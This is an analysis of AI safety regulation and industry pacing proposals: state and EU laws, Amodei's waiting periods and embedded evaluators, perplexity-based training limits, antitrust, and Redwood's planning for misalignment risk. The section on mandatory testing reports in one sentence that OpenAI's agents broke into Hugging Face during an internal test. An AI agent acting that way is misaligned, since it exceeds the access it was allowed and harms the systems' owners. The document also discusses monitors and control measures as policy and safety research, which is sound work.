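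In a LessWrong comment, Roger Dearnaley makes a numerical case for Anthropic staying in the race. If powerful AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when anyone else does, Anthropic lowers the odds of a good outcome by stopping alone. This assumes that Anthropic would win if it competed and that its presence doesn't affect its rivals. If it has only an even chance of winning, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70% if it competes and 60% if it drops out. If its presence also makes everyone hurry enough to lower the 80% and 60% chances by ten percentage points each, the advantage of competing disappears. Some of that advantage returns if Anthropic also persuades rivals to adopt better safeguards, but nobody has measured either effect.

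The practices that have spread so far suggest that recruits and customers mainly reward those that are visible and inconvenience them little. A safety framework is easy to publish and praise. Rivals also promised to give evaluators access, but Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given them the full access that employees have, partly to protect intellectual property. When Anthropic began storing business customers' requests for 30 days, OpenAI offered those customers more privacy, and Anthropic backed down.

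## Rules that bind every developer

Anthropic would have risked losing fewer customers by storing their requests if a law had required OpenAI to do the same. The same is true of any safeguard that costs money or annoys customers, because if every developer must have it, none can win business by leaving it out. Companies also argue this way. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until outsiders had approved its guardrails. OpenAI replied that it was open to policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to thezvi.

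The argument has three premises:

1. The rule covers every developer that customers could switch to.
2. Someone can check whether each developer complies.
3. The safeguard that the rule requires works.

Suppose a safeguard costs a company 3% of its revenue, and a company that adopts it alone loses another 10% to rivals without it. A rule that binds everyone cuts the total cost from 13% to 3%. If a quarter of the lost business would have gone to rivals the rule doesn't cover, the cost is about 5.5%, or more if other customers also switch to those rivals. Incomplete coverage therefore weakens the argument for a rule but doesn't defeat it. Poor enforcement has much the same effect, since a developer that can cheat unnoticed is effectively exempt. If the safeguard doesn't work, the rule only makes every product more expensive.

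### What existing laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, secure them and report serious incidents (summarised in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU. These duties began in August 2025, but models already on sale by then got two extra years. The Act requires developers to do these kinds of work and to reduce risk, but it lets them design the safeguards.

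California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims. The law places the most duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them for breaking it.

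Because SB 53 holds a company to its own written promises, the company has a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, and thezvi takes this as proof that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real". A kinder explanation is that lawyers word a promise more narrowly when breaking it is illegal. Either way, the law enforces only what the company chose to put in the compliance document.

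New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the Californian model but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. SB 315, which Illinois passed in 2026, adds annual audits. An audit makes it harder for a company to misreport what it does, but a company with weak safeguards can pass if it describes them accurately. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei classes all three state laws as transparency legislation. Anthropic supported each of them.

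California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic if its third-quarter revenue continued for a year. A company could treat the Californian fine as a small expense, but not the resulting publicity.

None of these laws requires a developer to keep a model's reasoning readable, store customers' requests or have a person approve an agent's actions. They spread the cost of testing and reporting across the industry and leave the more expensive design decisions to each company. Ziosi and colleagues defend this as a starting point because a law written too early may entrench policies that don't work. The disclosures are meant to provide the evidence for stricter rules.

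### Mandatory testing and embedded evaluators

By June, Amodei thought it was time for stricter rules. He proposed treating powerful models like aircraft, which cannot fly until a regulator has approved them. Outside testers would examine each model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model's release.

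Anthropic's accompanying framework would also require each developer to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to it and publish a risk report at least every six months. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, which is meant to address the risk that developers might look for the most lenient one.

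In his November essay, Amodei proposed that the government's power to block models also cover training and internal use. This would close a large gap. A rule that covered only releases would not have applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

Testing finished models also reveals little about how a company trained them. Amodei therefore wants every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether safety practices work as described, report incidents and examine training as it happens. The plan first appeared in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which cites bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff as a precedent.

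Banking also shows the limits of access. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the US Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Evaluators whom a company invites are in a weaker position than bank supervisors because they have no legal power to demand documents or order changes, though a law could give them both powers.

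Computing power may be easier to audit than safety practices. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their computing power among customers, safety work and capability research, and that independent auditors verify the figures. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capability research and 4% for safeguard classifiers. An auditor can compare the total with the chips the company owns, though the company could still mislabel capability research as safety work.

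### A waiting period between generations

Amodei's most specific proposal would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. This would give people time to study each model before it influenced the next.

Anthropic's voluntary version lasts only 14 days. The difference fits the competition argument, because a wait of 60 to 90 days is longer than the typical seven-week lead on Epoch AI's index. A company that adopted the longer wait alone could lose its lead before its best model began helping with research.

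The wait may achieve less than its length suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. The group's model uses the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only significant improvements, so a developer might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

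The group prefers to limit the share of computing power used for capability research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Both estimates come from the same group and rest on a speculative model of how AI speeds up research. They are more useful for comparing the proposals than for predicting dates.

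Amodei's final principle would stop developers from advancing past set levels of capability until their safety measures had caught up. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against a common version of this idea, in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. His main objection is that nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to approve, and companies would carry on much as before "with a stamp of approval". He also thinks such a rule acts too late, like a driver who brakes only at the edge of a cliff.

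Westover's objection applies less to waiting periods and caps on computing power, because an auditor can count days or chips without deciding whether a model is safe. But a developer could obey either rule and still learn nothing useful in the time it gained.

### Shared limits and perplexity

A rule about levels of capability needs a way to measure them. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model text it has not seen before and records the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity over *n* tokens is the average of the negative logarithms:

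log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, and its log-perplexity is 0.69. A lower score means better prediction.

OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Later models have scored below 0.8 (lower is better). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to more than 45% for the later models.

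Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking models' alignment to get worse. He wants developers to agree on limits that none will cross until they can monitor models better, for example by inventing a successor to monitors that read the chain of thought. The 0.68 to 0.70 range is a forecast, not his proposed limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named neither a first limit nor a date.

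The scores are hard to compare between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 117 for each. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens, its score is 0.90. If the other splits it into 180, its score is 0.65, and it appears to have passed the range that worries Pachocki. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models the same score. The developers would also need a common test text that none of them had trained on, and OpenAI's private code cannot serve as one.

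Progress that perplexity does not capture is harder to deal with. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The models still improved enormously, mainly because of what OpenAI did after pretraining, including teaching them to reason. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress, and would encourage developers to put more effort into the later stages of training. Pachocki proposes combining perplexity with other measurements but does not specify which ones.

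His proposal had a downside for OpenAI, because publishing the scores showed competitors how its pretraining was going. He wrote that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this.

### What competition law lets rivals agree

Developers could adopt a shared limit without a law, but an agreement between competitors to hold back their products closely resembles a cartel. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that a group could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

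Rivals can still publish safety research, lobby together for a law, and decide individually to delay a model. They can also write technical standards, which courts usually judge by their effect on competition. Agreements that limit what companies sell or when they sell it are the riskiest. That is why, in September, Mowshowitz urged Anthropic to hold back its next powerful models without announcing any commitment to do so.

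Suspicion of such agreements can protect safety as well as obstruct it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it revealed the cartel. AI developers that agreed on a common level of monitoring might likewise settle on a low one, and none would then gain by exceeding it.

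Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form an industry standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, thezvi reports. It could develop shared testing methods, which any law would also need. But the three founders are far from the only developers, and companies can use a standards body against their competitors. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against a maker of steel electrical conduit that had packed a standards meeting with its supporters to keep plastic conduit out of the electrical code.

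Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Mowshowitz says companies face no antitrust problem if they act in response to a law or a lawsuit. That is roughly right for what the law or court requires, but companies that agreed among themselves to do more could still face an antitrust claim.

### Open-weight and Chinese competitors

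An American law would not cover some important rivals. Many of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated in September that they were just over four months behind the leading closed American models, according to Tom's Hardware.

A government can require tests before a developer releases an open-weight model in its territory, but it can't make the developer monitor the model afterwards, because customers run it on their own computers. Customers can also remove the safeguards, and Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told Tom's Hardware that people already distribute versions that no longer refuse harmful requests. A law that required monitoring of every request would therefore add to the cost of closed models and give customers another reason to switch to open-weight ones.

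Chinese developers might also slow down if American ones did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked and sometimes obtain secrets. If American companies had to hold finished models back for longer, Chinese developers would be learning from older models, and the gap would probably stay about the same. Limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

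These estimates imply a limit on how long American companies could hold models back. If they delayed by six months, Chinese developers would fall back by about six months too, and customers would see the same gap as before. But following American models speeds Chinese developers up by only about seven months, so a one-year delay would shrink that gap to a month or two. The 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal are well within the limit, and companies could still sell the new model during his waiting period.

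Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, agree that American rules would slow China too. They suggest starting with those rules and aiming for an international agreement. In his reply to Amodei, Lifland argues that such an agreement is probably necessary, because making advanced AI safe will take many years and the American lead is much shorter than that. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and he relies much less on an agreement with China. How widely a rule must apply therefore depends on how long the safety work will take.

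### Who writes the rules

Another objection is that the companies asking for regulation would profit from it. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many AI executives sincerely believe what they say about safety. But he pointed out that their companies are vulnerable to cheaper competitors and need investors' money. He fears regulation could let them form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of the companies' calls for a slowdown suspicious, since Chinese models were undercutting their prices.

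Compliance costs can favour large companies even if nobody intends it. An annual audit costing $10 million (an invented figure) would take about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 1.7% of the revenue of a company that earns $600 million. California's revenue threshold spares smaller companies the most extensive duties, but it also exempts a small developer with a dangerous model from them.

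Developers' mixed motives don't make their proposals wrong, but they are a reason to check the details. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's June framework describes federal preemption, which would stop states from making their own rules, in far more detail than the methods, thresholds and assessors the federal system would need. A law written this way could free developers from state regulation years before the federal replacement worked.

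Amodei's November proposal is less open to this criticism. He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he says that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Both positions would burden Anthropic. Mandatory waits and limits would still benefit one of the leading companies, because they make it harder for others to catch up quickly.

Von Thun wants to keep companies from deciding what safety means. He cites the EU's law as an example, supports competition rules that make it easier to change suppliers, and opposes closing the market to Chinese products. But governments need people who understand the technology, and few people do. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

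Officials may also make mistakes. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and in the same June essay he complains that drug approval typically takes seven to eight years. If every AI company had to wait equally long for approval, their competitive positions would change little, but the public would lose the benefits of the better models.

Amodei wants a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk is so poor, but he would still rather trust the government than companies judging their own products. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks the worst mistakes are likely if nobody works out the details in advance, because a frightened government will then adopt whatever flawed plan is available.

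### Planning for developers who will not pay

A federal law may not come soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and their leaders want a bill, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Supporters of regulation also disagree about what they want. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

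Some researchers at Redwood Research have therefore planned for much worse conditions. Ryan Greenblatt's essay *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes four scenarios that differ in how much time and effort people are willing to spend on safety. In the best case, an international agreement allows about ten years of careful work. With support from the US government alone, there might be one to three years, and a careful company acting by itself might use a lead of a few months for safety work. In the worst case, the leading company does not take the danger seriously, and at most a few dozen employees work on reducing it, with a small share of the computing power.

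Ten years would be enough to try entirely new ways of building AI, but the few concerned employees need safeguards that are ready to use and require little effort from their colleagues. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, examines their position in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). They cannot insist on anything that would noticeably slow the company down, so the burden a safeguard places on the company matters nearly as much as how well it works. Outsiders can help by developing safeguards that are easy to adopt and run before those employees need them.

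Such planning risks making a reckless race seem acceptable. Zvi Mowshowitz responds to a similar argument by the blogger Scott Alexander in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, so people should also prepare for the race to continue. He worries that if everyone concerned about safety refuses to work for AI companies, only less careful people will remain. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that employees who resign publicly do raise the alarm.

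The two sides disagree mostly about where concerned people should work and what they should demand in public. Cheap safeguards are useful under either strategy. A company that cares little about safety might still accept a classifier like Anthropic's, which adds about 1% to computation, but the company would be very unlikely to wait 60 days before using its best model for research unless a law made its competitors wait too.
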